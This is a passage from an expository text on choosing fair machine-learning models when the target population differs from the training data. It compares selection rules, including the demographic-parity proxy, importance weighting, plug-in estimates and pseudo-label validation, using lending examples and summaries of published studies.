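Suppose a researcher trains one method with four settings of its fairness weight. As in the example with candidates A and B, the target has equal numbers of men and women, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women would repay. For simplicity, validation accuracy equals target accuracy.

| Fairness weight | Accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap | Accuracy minus parity gap | Accuracy minus odds gap |
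|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.214 | 0.09 | 0.611 | 0.735 |
| Low | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.02 | 0.676 | **0.804** |
| Medium | 0.804 | 0.044 | 0.08 | 0.760 | 0.724 |
| High | 0.780 | 0.004 | 0.12 | **0.776** | 0.660 |

A researcher who selects on accuracy alone reports the model with no fairness weight. One who has target labels and selects on accuracy minus the equalized-odds gap reports the model with the low weight, and concludes that the method removes most of the unfairness with almost no loss of accuracy. One who uses the proxy rule reports the model with the high weight, and concludes that the method loses 4.5 points of accuracy and makes equalized odds worse.

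The proxy rule has chosen a model that is off the true Pareto frontier. Under equalized odds, only the models with no weight and a low weight are on the frontier, and the high-weight model is worse than the other three on both accuracy and equalized odds. But all four are on the frontier of accuracy and parity gap, so a researcher without target labels would see no sign of a problem.

Oracle selection shows how good a method can get, but not what a lender without target labels would get, because that lender can't know that the low weight is best. In this example, a lender that read about an odds gap of 0.02 and then used the proxy rule would get a gap of 0.12.

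### A comparison that mixed two selection rules

In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) studied the lender's problem with photographs of faces. They had labelled images from one collection, UTKFace, and wanted a model that would be accurate and fair on another, FairFace, whose labels they did not use for training. The model predicted gender, and the sensitive attribute was race.

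Laftr, one of An and colleagues' baselines, trains only on source images. It trains the model against a second network that learns to predict a person's race from the model's internal representation. Two other baselines add unlabelled target images to Laftr. DANN trains the network to represent source and target images alike. FixMatch uses the model's own confident predictions as labels, and trains it to give the same answer when an image is rotated, sheared or brightened. An and colleagues propose a version of FixMatch that gives more weight to combinations of race and predicted gender for which the model makes few confident predictions.

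Every model was trained for 200 passes through the data, and the version with the highest accuracy minus equalized odds gap on a validation set was kept. Laftr's validation set came from the source, while the methods that trained on unlabelled target images used a labelled validation set from the target.

| Method | Labels used for selection | Target accuracy (%) | Target odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
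| Laftr | source | 74.35 | 9.79 |
| Laftr+DANN | target | 74.28 | 8.27 |
| Laftr+FixMatch | target | 83.87 | 9.32 |
| Proposed method with Laftr | target | 85.52 | 5.70 |

The proposed method and Laftr+FixMatch share a selection rule, so the comparison is fair. Averaged over five runs, the proposed method is 1.65 points more accurate and its odds gap is 3.62 points smaller. These differences are large compared with the variation between runs. An and colleagues found a similar improvement when they used another fairness method, CFair, in place of Laftr. Accuracy rose from 83.11% to 84.48%, and the odds gap fell from 7.89 to 5.43. These results are good evidence that the extra weighting helps someone who can select models with target labels.

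The comparison with plain Laftr is harder to interpret because the proposed method had target labels for selection and Laftr did not. The proposed method is 11.17 points more accurate, and its odds gap is 4.09 points smaller, but An and colleagues did not measure how much the labels contributed to these differences. They could have done so by also using the target validation set to choose among Laftr's saved versions, or by using source labels to choose the version of every method.

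Laftr+DANN was also selected using target labels, yet it was no more accurate than Laftr, so this advantage alone probably doesn't explain a gain of 11 points. It could explain more of the fairness results. Laftr's odds gap was 1.52 points smaller with DANN than without it, and CFair's was 2.00 points smaller. Improvements of this size could come from better training, from better selection, or from chance, since the odds gaps varied by about two points between runs.

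Another variant of the proposed method left the target images out of the consistency training and still reached 82.43% accuracy with an odds gap of 5.85 points. An and colleagues don't say whether they selected this version with source or target labels. If they used source labels, most of the improvement over Laftr was available without any target data, but if they used target labels, some of the improvement may have come from those labels.

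The proxy rule might have worked reasonably well on these faces. In the FairFace test set, 46% of the white people and 51% of the Black people are women, so differing base rates could add at most 0.05 to the parity gap. But nobody reported the result of selecting these models with the proxy rule.

### Four artificial shifts

An and colleagues also tested their methods on computer-generated images of cubes and cylinders, which let them control what changed. The model had to identify the shape. The sensitive attribute was colour (red or yellow), and the objects came in eight sizes.

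| Shift | What changes between source and target |
|---|---|
| Mix of sizes | Small objects are more common in the source, large ones in the target |
| Colour and shape | The colour that is 80% cylinders becomes 20% cylinders, and the other colour does the reverse |
| New sizes | The source has only the two smallest sizes, and the target includes larger ones |
| Combined | New sizes appear and the link between colour and shape also reverses |

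Laftr stayed accurate and fair on the target when only the mix of sizes or the link between colour and shape changed, although both training and selection used only source data. The change in the link between colour and shape is a group-conditional prior shift, so the odds gap should carry over. An and colleagues prove that the gap also carries over when the mix of sizes changes, if the model is fair at every size.

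Laftr did poorly when the target had new sizes, and DANN didn't help when the new sizes were the only change. FixMatch improved accuracy but could leave the model unfair, while the proposed method did well on both accuracy and fairness. Labelled target images would be most useful for selection under these size shifts, because source images can't be used to tell which version of a model recognises large objects. Laftr's poor results may therefore come partly from its selection rule.

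The proxy rule would have failed badly on all four shifts. In every source and target, cylinders make up 80% of one colour and 20% of the other, so a perfect classifier has a parity gap of 0.60 and scores 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Half of all the objects are cubes, so a model that calls everything a cube is 50% accurate, has no gap, and scores 0.50, which is higher than the perfect classifier's score.

### The same methods under different rules

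The benchmark by Tan and colleagues applies two selection rules to the same three methods on seven image datasets, which isolates the effect of the rule. The methods are standard training; RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images; and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly.

One rule picks the candidate with the best overall performance. The other also uses performance on each group. For standard training, it picks the model closest to the utopia point described earlier. For the other two methods, it first searches for candidates that outperform this standard model on both groups, then picks the one with the smallest performance gap between the groups.

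On HAM10000, the skin-lesion dataset used to compare patients by age, changing the selection rule reversed the ranking on equalized odds. Performance here is AUC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. As before, a higher equalized-odds score is fairer.

| Method | AUC, overall rule | Odds score, overall rule | AUC, group rule | Odds score, group rule |
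|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.27 | 86.99 | 88.35 | 86.79 |
| RandAugment | 89.53 | 86.34 | 89.09 | 88.43 |
| GroupDRO | 88.96 | 86.12 | 87.66 | 90.94 |

The selection rule changes which method looks fairest. With the overall rule, standard training looks slightly fairer than the other two methods. With the group rule, it looks the least fair, more than four points behind GroupDRO. The order isn't certain, since the odds score for standard training varied by about three points between runs.

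Selecting models with the group rule doesn't always improve equalized odds. On Waterbirds, a bird dataset whose groups are land and water backgrounds, switching GroupDRO from the overall rule to the group rule halved its accuracy gap, from 4.05 points to 2.02. But its equalized odds score fell from 71.88 to 67.31, and its accuracy from 86.78% to 85.46%.

The two rules gave different results in 19 of the 21 combinations of method and dataset. The group rule selects for a smaller performance gap between groups, and it reduced that gap in 16 of the 19. It improved the equalized odds score in only nine, which is no better than chance. Tan and colleagues had labelled validation data and no change of population, so this is fairly direct evidence that choosing models by one fairness measure can't be relied on to improve another.

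The odds score moved by more than one point in only four of the 21 combinations, all on HAM10000 or Waterbirds. The typical effect is probably even smaller, because Tan and colleagues picked these three methods for showing a more visible difference from selection than the others. They didn't test demographic parity as a selection rule, and the effect could be larger when the target differs from the source.

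### Labels that depend on the model's decisions

In lending, even a researcher who collects target labels may choose a model using an incorrect fairness measurement, because lenders observe repayment only for applicants they approve. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows how this affects equal opportunity, which requires equal TPRs but not equal FPRs. Suppose a lender computes the TPR using only the people its model approved. Every repayer in that sample was approved, so the TPR is 1 in both groups and the measured gap is 0, whatever the true gap is.

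(This applies when the lender evaluates the same model that made the decisions. If it tests a new candidate on people an older model approved, the measured gap can be above 0, but it still leaves out every repayer the older model refused.)

The study simulated a lender making repeated decisions about Black and white applicants with different credit scores. One of the methods it tested, POCAR, learns a lending policy by trial and error, with a penalty for unfairness. The researchers tried 12 settings and kept the one with the highest reward among those with an average gap below 0.05. If none qualified, they kept the one with the smallest gap.

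| Method | Gap used for tuning | True TPR gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no fairness penalty) | approved people only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR | approved people only | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR (Oracle) | true gap | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF (proposed) | gap with predicted outcomes filled in | 0.03 | 1,246 |

When the gap was measured on approved people only, all 12 POCAR settings scored 0 and passed, so the researchers were in effect choosing by reward alone. The setting they chose was no fairer than PPO, which ignores fairness. The oracle version used the true gap for both training and selection, so the drop from 0.37 to 0.05 can't be attributed to selection alone.

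The comparison between SELLF and ordinary POCAR shows the benefit of accounting for missing labels, but not which method would be better if both had the same information. The oracle version of POCAR is a closer comparison for that question, and SELLF's lead over it is much smaller.

Oracle access also didn't guarantee a better result. A second simulation, of bail decisions, measured fairness as the difference in accuracy between groups. POCAR's gap was 0.06 when it had data only on released people and 0.08 when it had access to the true gap. An oracle can only choose among the candidates that training produces. Each method also had only one training run, so a difference this small may be chance.

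### Selection noise

Target labels are often scarce, so oracle selection can be noisy as well. If each group has 100 people whose true outcome is positive and a TPR near 0.8, each measured TPR has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. The difference between two groups' measured TPRs has a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 0.057.

Suppose every candidate has a true TPR difference of 0.10, and a researcher picks the one with the lowest measured difference. The table gives the average measured difference of the selected candidate if the errors are roughly normal. A negative number means the other group appears slightly ahead.

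| Number of candidates | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 20 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

With 20 independent candidates, the lowest estimate is about zero, so the researcher would seem to have found a fair model when none exists. A researcher who picks the smallest absolute difference would get about 0.02 on average. The estimates for real candidates usually have correlated errors because the researcher tests the candidates on the same people and they make many of the same decisions. This correlation weakens the effect, particularly for versions saved during a single training run, as in the experiments by An and colleagues.

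A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen model, and here that estimate would average 0.10. But if the candidates did differ in fairness, noise in the validation set could still have led the researcher to choose a less fair one, and the test set can't correct that choice.

In their benchmark, Tan and colleagues allowed 100 to 200 searches for each method on each dataset. They selected a model on validation data and recorded whether it improved on standard training for both groups, only the worse-off group, or neither. On the test set, the model fell into the same category in only 49 of 90 cases. In 13 cases, it helped the better-off group and harmed the other, an outcome their rule had excluded during selection.

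The number of candidates also affects comparisons between methods. If the researcher reported the validation numbers in the table above, a method with 20 independent candidates would look about 0.04 fairer than one with five. The proxy rule has the same problem, but data on unlabelled applicants is cheaper to collect, so a lender can reduce noise in the parity gap more easily than in the odds gap.

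In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose a candidate on one part of the data and use the rest to calculate an upper limit on its demographic-parity gap. If that limit is above the user's threshold, their method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. They warn that limits on unfairness can be too low if researchers estimate them on training and validation data.

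A lender could apply the same idea to its unlabelled applicants. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the parity gap is below 0.10. It chooses a candidate model using half of its applicants, then measures a gap of 0.06 on the other half, which contains 500 women and 500 men. With acceptance rates near one half, the standard error is about 0.03 and the upper limit is 0.12, so the model fails. It would pass if the lender measured the same gap on about 1,200 applicants of each sex. The guarantee would cover only the parity gap, and only for future applicants who resemble those in the test half.

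### Frontiers compared with single points

Researchers can plot the whole frontier that a method produces as its fairness weight changes, instead of reporting one model. This avoids choosing a weight, but the comparison is unfair if the other methods get only one point each, as the baselines do in a plot by Havaldar and colleagues.

Suppose two methods both produce the four models from the start of this section. A researcher plots the first method's frontier, which consists of the models with no weight and a low weight, and uses the proxy rule to pick a single model for the second. The rule picks the high-weight model, which has an accuracy of 0.780 and an odds gap of 0.12. Both models on the frontier beat it, so the first method looks clearly better even though the two methods are identical.

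An and colleagues varied the weights and drew frontiers for their own method and the baselines on the face data, which is a fairer comparison. But drawing a frontier with target labels is still a form of oracle selection, because it leaves out every model that another model beats on both accuracy and fairness in the target data. A lender without target labels couldn't identify those models, so it could choose one well below the frontier even when using the method with the best frontier.

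### The best trade-off any model could reach

A frontier made from trained models also doesn't show whether a better model is possible. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator of the best trade-off any model could achieve. It uses *soft labels*, which give each person's probability of a positive outcome instead of the outcome itself.

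If fairness doesn't matter, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose soft label is at least 0.5. To reduce the parity gap at the lowest cost in accuracy, the best rule raises the cutoff for one group and lowers it for the other. If q is a group's share of the population, the cutoffs are

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2q_1} \quad \text{for group 1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2q_0} \quad \text{for group 0}$$

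Changing λ traces the best possible trade-off. Sharma and colleagues search for the values of λ that give the gaps they want, and estimate the error at each value from the soft labels.

Here is a small example with five women (group 0) and five men (group 1).

| Group | Soft labels | Approved with a cutoff of 0.5 | Approved with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.90, 0.60, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 | 2 | 3 (cutoff 0.4) |
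| Men | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.20 | 4 | 3 (cutoff 0.6) |

With a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, the parity gap is 0.40 and the expected error is 25%. The expected error is the average, over all ten people, of the probability that the decision is a mistake. For example, that probability is 0.40 for approving the woman with a soft label of 0.60 and 0.45 for refusing the woman with a soft label of 0.45. With λ = 0.1, the parity gap falls to 0 and the expected error rises to 27%. No model with the same information about these people could have equal acceptance rates and a lower expected error.

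The soft labels also give the TPR, which is the sum of the soft labels of the people approved divided by the sum for the whole group. With a cutoff of 0.5, the TPR is 0.67 for women and 0.94 for men. With equal acceptance rates, it is 0.87 for women and 0.76 for men. Equalizing the acceptance rates reverses the TPR difference, even though it is done here in the most accurate way.

A limit like this helps to interpret published results. If a method has equal acceptance rates and a 35% error on a population where the limit is 27%, a better model or selection rule might close some of the gap. If its reported error is 24%, the researchers may have selected a lucky result, or the soft labels may be wrong.

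Sharma and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data, on images with soft labels from several human annotators, and on Adult. At a given level of fairness, the estimated limit had a lower error than three competing methods. A fourth method, MIFPO, often went below the limit for demographic parity. They explain that MIFPO calculates a different lower bound, which real classifiers may not be able to reach, so MIFPO's lower values don't show that their own limit is too high.

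The estimator covers demographic parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds, though it can still give a partial lower limit on error for equalized odds. A model with an average odds gap of 0.05 can't have a TPR difference above 0.10, so its error can't be lower than the equal opportunity limit at a TPR difference of 0.10. The true limit for equalized odds may be higher, since the partial limit ignores differences in FPR.

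The guarantees also assume that the soft labels are correct. On Adult, they came from a logistic regression, a simple model that may miss patterns in the data, so a more flexible model could in principle beat the estimated limit. The lender would also need soft labels for its new applicants. It could train a model on old customers to predict each new applicant's chance of repaying, but those probabilities would be valid for the new applicants only under covariate shift.

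## What can replace the demographic-parity proxy, and what does each method assume?

A lender that wants a small equalized-odds gap can try to estimate that gap instead of using demographic parity as a proxy. It would estimate each candidate model's TPR and FPR among the new applicants, then choose a model by its estimated accuracy and odds gap. These estimates need either an assumption about how the regions differ or some repayment records from the new region, as the two labellings in the first section showed.

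### Giving some old customers more weight

Under covariate shift, the lender can reuse its old records if it corrects for the change in the mix of people. *Importance weighting* does this by giving each old customer the weight

$$w(x,a) = \frac{P_T(X=x \mid A=a)}{P_S(X=x \mid A=a)}$$

so a customer whose type is twice as common in the new region counts twice. The estimated TPR is the weighted share of a group's repayers whom the model approves:

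$$\widehat{TPR}_a = \frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a,\,Y_i=1} w_i \hat{Y}_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a,\,Y_i=1} w_i}$$

The FPR formula is the same, with defaulters in place of repayers.

In an earlier example, the share of women with a long order history fell from 80% to 30%. Here are those who repaid among 1,000 women from the old customer base.

| Order history | Repayers | Repayers approved | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
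| Long | 320 | 304 | 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 |
| Short | 80 | 44 | 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 |

Weighting lowers the estimate of the women's TPR from 348/400 = 0.87 to (304 × 0.375 + 44 × 3.5)/(320 × 0.375 + 80 × 3.5) = 268/400 = 0.67, the true value in the new region. The lender could see signs of this problem in the target parity gap, but the weighted estimate gives the size of the TPR difference.

The method needs *overlap*, meaning that every type of person in the new region must also appear in the old records. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 old customers had a short history, and 8 of those repaid. Each of the 8 would get a weight of 35, and together they would make up 70% of the total. If the model refused one more of them, the estimated TPR would fall by almost 0.09.

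With many inputs, the lender can't count types of people in this way. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You et al., 2019) gets the weights from a classifier that predicts whether a record comes from the source (old customers) or the target (new applicants). If the lender has equal numbers of both, an old customer with a predicted 0.8 chance of being a new applicant gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one with a chance of 0.99 gets a weight of 99. Fewer old customers determine the result when the two populations are easier to tell apart.

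*Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (Schumann, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which Kallus and Zhou corrected fairness measures for covariate shift to deal with biased label collection. Lenders also face this problem, in the form of selective labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies how to evaluate a fixed model under both selective labels and covariate shift, but it estimates average prediction loss, not fairness.

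### Using predicted repayment in place of real repayment

Another estimate for covariate shift uses the soft labels that Sharma and colleagues used to find the best possible trade-off. The lender trains an outcome model on old customers, and uses it to give each new applicant i a probability of repaying, pᵢ. It then puts these probabilities where the outcomes would go, which is why statisticians call the result a *plug-in* estimate:

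$$\widehat{TPR}_a = \frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} p_i \hat{Y}_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} p_i} \qquad \widehat{FPR}_a = \frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} (1-p_i) \hat{Y}_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} (1-p_i)}$$

Suppose four women apply for loans with repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and a candidate model approves the first two. The expected number of repayers is 2.0, of whom 1.5 are approved, so the estimated TPR is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. The expected number of defaulters is also 2.0, of whom 0.5 are approved, so the estimated FPR is 0.5/2.0 = 0.25.

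The probabilities have to be *calibrated* within each group, which means that of the people in a group with a predicted chance of 60%, about 60% do repay. Suppose four men have the same four probabilities and the candidate approves the same two, so the estimated odds gap is 0. The men's probabilities are correct, but the outcome model's probabilities are too low for the two refused women, whose true chances are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's TPR is then 1.5/2.4 = 0.63 and their FPR is 0.5/1.6 = 0.31, so the true odds gap is 0.09.

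The estimate is correct if, in each group, the average probability matches the repayment rate among approved people and, separately, among refused people, even if some individual probabilities are wrong. But candidate models approve different people, so the probabilities could meet this condition for one model and not for another, and the lender would then be comparing a good estimate with a bad one.

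A calibration-based estimate can be misleading when its formula doesn't suit the data. Gao and Gronsbell showed this in a simulation of a method by Ji and colleagues, which calibrates a model's scores with a particular formula and uses the results as soft labels. The formula was fitted to 400 labelled people, but it didn't suit the data because the scores were better for some people than for others. The method substantially underestimated the difference in TPR, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labelled people, that fell below 40%, because the intervals became narrower but were still centred on a wrong estimate.

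That method had labels from the population it was assessing, whereas the lender would calibrate on old customers and assume covariate shift for the calibration to hold on the new population. *Pseudo-Calibration* warns that models adapted to an unlabelled target often give poorly calibrated probabilities there.

Poor overlap also harms the plug-in estimate, but it is harder to notice there. With importance weighting, the lender can see that a few customers have enormous weights. An outcome model returns a probability for every applicant, including those unlike anyone in the old records, and the lender can't tell from the probability that it is a guess. Checking the weights is therefore useful even if the lender prefers the plug-in estimate.

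### Estimating the new base rates

If nothing but the base rates within groups has changed, the lender can measure TPR and FPR on old customers, since both stay the same in the new region. It still needs the new base rates to calculate accuracy there. Asiaee and Aryan give two ways to estimate these rates from unlabelled applicants.

One way is to rearrange the identity for the acceptance rate:

$$\hat{\pi}_{T,a} = \frac{AR_{T,a} - FPR_a}{TPR_a - FPR_a}$$

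Candidate C from the earlier example had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 for women, and approved 56% of the women in the new region. The estimate is (0.56 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.60, which is the women's true base rate there. The lender can then calculate that target accuracy is 0.800 for C and 0.788 for D. Since the odds gap is 0 for C and 0.12 for D, the lender would choose C, whereas the proxy rule chose D.

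The other method starts from a calibrated outcome model and the old base rate. If the base rate has risen from 0.40 to 0.60, each woman's odds of repaying rise by a factor of (0.60/0.40)/(0.40/0.60) = 2.25, so a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.69. The lender doesn't know the new base rate, so it guesses one, corrects everyone's probability, and uses the average of the corrected probabilities as its next guess. It repeats this until the guess stops changing. Asiaee and Aryan found that the two methods gave almost identical results in their experiments. They recommend the repeated correction when the outcome model is well calibrated and the rearranged identity when it may not be.

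Both become unreliable when the model separates repayers from defaulters poorly. The rearranged identity divides by TPR − FPR, so an error of 0.03 in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 0.05 in the base rate when TPR − FPR is 0.6, and 0.30 when it is 0.1.

Asiaee and Aryan used the estimated base rates to set a cutoff for each group to achieve demographic parity in the target. In the artificial test described earlier, this gave a parity gap of 0.020, an average odds gap of about 0.076 and an accuracy of about 0.81. Equalizing the acceptance rates without estimating base rates gave nearly the same results. Tuning the cutoffs with target labels gave a parity gap of 0.037, an odds gap of 0.052 and an accuracy of 0.818.

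On the resampled Adult data, parity cost more accuracy when the base rates were further apart.

| Target base rates | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.846 | 0.821 |

These experiments measured how well the method enforces parity, not how well it chooses among candidates by their odds gap. To choose among candidates, the lender would leave the cutoffs alone and use only the estimates. In the artificial data, about 500 unlabelled people per group were enough to bring the parity gap below 0.05, so sample size may not be the main difficulty. Whether only the base rates have changed matters more.

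If the lender makes this assumption when the change is really a covariate shift, its estimates can be wrong. In the order-history example, the women's acceptance rate fell to 0.328, and the model's TPR and FPR on old customers were 0.87 and 0.10. The formula gives a base rate of (0.328 − 0.10)/0.77 = 0.30, but the true share of women who would repay is 0.40. The lender would estimate an odds gap of 0 when the true gap is 0.10, and it would expect the model to be 89% accurate for women when it is 81% accurate.

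Comparing several candidates provides a partial check, because a group's base rate doesn't depend on the model. Suppose another candidate has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 for women with long histories, and a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30 for those with short ones. The same formula then gives a base rate of about 0.42. If large samples give estimates as far apart as 0.30 and 0.42, something other than the base rates has changed. Estimates that agree don't prove the assumption, since the candidates may all be wrong in the same way.

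### Why a candidate's own predictions can't serve as labels

Using each candidate model's own predictions as the missing labels, instead of fitting an outcome model, always gives a perfect score. If the label is Ŷ itself, everyone with a positive label was approved and everyone with a negative label was refused. TPR is 1 and FPR is 0 in every group that contains both approvals and refusals, so the estimated odds gap is 0 and the estimated accuracy is 100%. These estimates therefore can't distinguish a good model from one whose approvals are arbitrary or discriminatory.

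Using each candidate's own probabilities is less obviously circular but has a similar fault. The candidate with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 had an estimated TPR of 0.75. Another candidate that makes the same four decisions with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 would have an estimated TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.01. Because their decisions are identical, both candidates have the same true TPR and FPR, and the second scores better only because it is more confident.

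The lender should therefore use one outcome model for all candidates and train it on separate data. Even then, if the lender turns that model's probabilities into yes-or-no labels, it measures how closely each candidate agrees with the outcome model. A candidate that copied the outcome model's mistakes would have an estimated odds gap of 0.

### Selection methods developed for accuracy

Researchers outside the fairness literature have long studied how to choose a model for an unlabelled target, mostly in image recognition. Their methods could replace the validation accuracy in the lender's rule, and some could in principle also estimate TPR and FPR. The tests described below all measured accuracy or a similar indicator of overall performance, not fairness.

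**Deep Embedded Validation** (DEV; You et al.) applies importance weighting to a neural network's internal representation of an image instead of the image itself. In a network adapted to the target, the representations of source and target images are usually more alike than the raw images, so the weights are less extreme. DEV also uses the fact that correct weights average 1. If the weights in a sample average 1.1, the estimated error is probably too high, and DEV adjusts it by an amount that depends on how strongly the weighted errors and the weights vary together.

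One test of DEV used computer-generated images as the source and photographs as the target. The candidate models were versions of one adaptation method with different settings.

| How the model was chosen | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest source error | 66.4 |
| Importance weighting with a standard network's representations | 54.7 |
| DEV without the adjustment | 70.2 |
| DEV | 72.4 |
| Target labels (oracle) | 72.6 |

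DEV came very close to the oracle here, while ordinary importance weighting did worse than ignoring the shift. But working with representations adds the assumption that covariate shift holds for what the network has kept, and a network can make two populations look alike by discarding whatever distinguishes them. If it discards order history, and new applicants have shorter histories, women with the same representation may repay at different rates in the two regions. The estimate would then be wrong even though the weights were all close to 1.

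**Pseudo-label validation.** This method uses an outcome model to label the target data and picks the candidate with the lowest error on those labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) split the labelled source data, usually in half. They train the candidates on one part and the outcome model on the other, then use the outcome model's predicted probabilities as labels. They assume covariate shift and warn that the labels may be biased without it. *Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (ICML 2026) uses the same approach, including to choose among fine-tuned neural networks, and finds that the error on such labels reliably follows the true error on the target.

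These methods work with imperfect labels because random mistakes affect all candidates alike. An earlier paper, *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (2023), explains why such mistakes can have a negligible effect, and the conference paper proves that selection depends on the systematic errors in the labels, not the random ones. For example, if 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a candidate that is 85% accurate scores 78% and one that is 80% accurate scores 74%, so their order stays the same. Weill and Wang therefore advise fitting the outcome model more closely to its data than usual, which makes its labels noisier but less systematically wrong.

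Equalized odds is not robust to random label errors in the same way. Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 for both sexes, but 60% of men and 20% of women would repay. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, many of the women labelled as repayers are really defaulters, because defaulters far outnumber repayers among women.

| Group | Base rate | Measured TPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
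| Men | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Women | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The measured odds gap is 0.11, although the true gap is 0. Labels that are good enough to identify the most accurate candidate may therefore be too poor to identify the fairest. Calibrated probabilities avoid this problem, which is a good reason to keep them as probabilities.

**Agreement among candidates.** In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) build target labels from the candidate models' predictions. They trained several adaptation algorithms to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and pneumonia in chest X-rays, and saved 150 versions of each. They then used each of thirteen existing selection methods, including DEV, to pick the best version of every algorithm. For each target image, they averaged the picked versions' predicted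 probabilities and took the more likely diagnosis as the label. They chose the version that agreed with these labels most often, giving both diagnoses equal weight.

| Selection method | Average target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest source error | 80.7 |
| DEV | 80.9 |
| DEV-N, a variant of DEV | 81.5 |
| Agreement | 84.5 |
| Target labels (oracle) | 90.8 |

The averages cover seven transfers between datasets, and agreement was the best method without target labels in five of them. It still scored more than six points below the oracle. DEV's advantage over source error, which was six points in its own test, almost disappeared here. The task was different and the pool of models was much more varied, so a lender can't assume a method will do as well on the lender's candidate models as it did in the paper that introduced it.

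Agreement assumes that the candidates' mistakes mostly cancel out. Candidates trained on the same past customers may well share their mistakes, and this matters more for fairness than for accuracy. If most candidates wrongly refuse women with short order histories, the labels inferred from their agreement will mark those women as defaulters. A candidate that correctly approves them would then seem to have a high FPR for women, so the method would penalise the fairest model in the pool.

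Label-free selection can also fail when base rates change. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared ways of choosing among image models for classifying white blood cells. When all cell types were equally common, selecting by agreement came within 0.051 of the best available model, while selecting by source accuracy fell 0.235 short. The study did not test agreement with unequal proportions of cell types. It did test selection by *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain or varied the predictions are, which failed consistently when those proportions changed. It concludes that no label-free method it examined had been shown to handle such changes. A lender faces the same kind of change if repayment rates differ between regions.

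*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest comparison. Test-time adaptation updates a model after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. The paper tests seven adaptation methods on five image datasets and compares several ways of choosing their settings. The only selection strategies that worked well throughout used some supervision, either from the original labelled data or from a few labelled target images.

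Some of the failures were severe. On one dataset, choosing the settings that gave the most confident predictions left a method called TENT with 5% accuracy, compared with 54% for the model before adaptation and 60% for oracle selection. A model that puts every image in the same category can be very confident, just as a constant model has no fairness gap. Choosing the settings with 100 randomly selected target labels gave 59%, and across the study this approach usually came within a percentage point of the oracle.

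### What a small labelled sample adds

One hundred labels may be enough to choose an accurate model because every labelled person counts towards accuracy. But only repayers count towards TPR, and the lender needs enough of them in each group to compare the two rates. Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men would repay, and a model's TPR is near 0.8 for both groups. The table shows how precisely the lender could measure the TPR difference if it knew the outcomes for a random sample of applicants.

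| Labelled people per group | Repayers per group | 95% margin, labels alone | 95% margin with 43.5% less variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | ±0.35 | ±0.26 |
| 100 | 20 | ±0.25 | ±0.19 |
| 500 | 100 | ±0.11 | ±0.08 |
| 2,500 | 500 | ±0.05 | ±0.04 |

With 100 labelled people per group, a measured difference of 0.10 could come from a model with no true difference or from one with a difference of 0.30. The margins in the top rows are rough because the usual formula is less reliable for small samples. Comparing two candidate models on the same people is somewhat easier because the models make many of the same mistakes, but the lender would still struggle to separate models whose between-group differences are within a few points of each other.

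The last column shows what unlabelled applicants can contribute. Its 43.5% comes from Gao and Gronsbell's method, Infairness, which uses the same formula as the plug-in estimate but gets its probabilities from target labels. For each group, Infairness fits a regression on the labelled people to predict the outcome from the model's score and decision, and any other useful information, such as age. It then applies the regression to all the unlabelled people and puts the resulting probabilities into the formulas for TPR and FPR.

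Including the decision in the regression makes the average predicted outcome among approved people match their average actual outcome in the labelled sample, apart from a small correction, and does the same for refused people. This is the condition the plug-in estimate requires, so in large samples Infairness gives the right answer even if the regression otherwise describes the data poorly. A poor fit mainly makes the estimate less precise.

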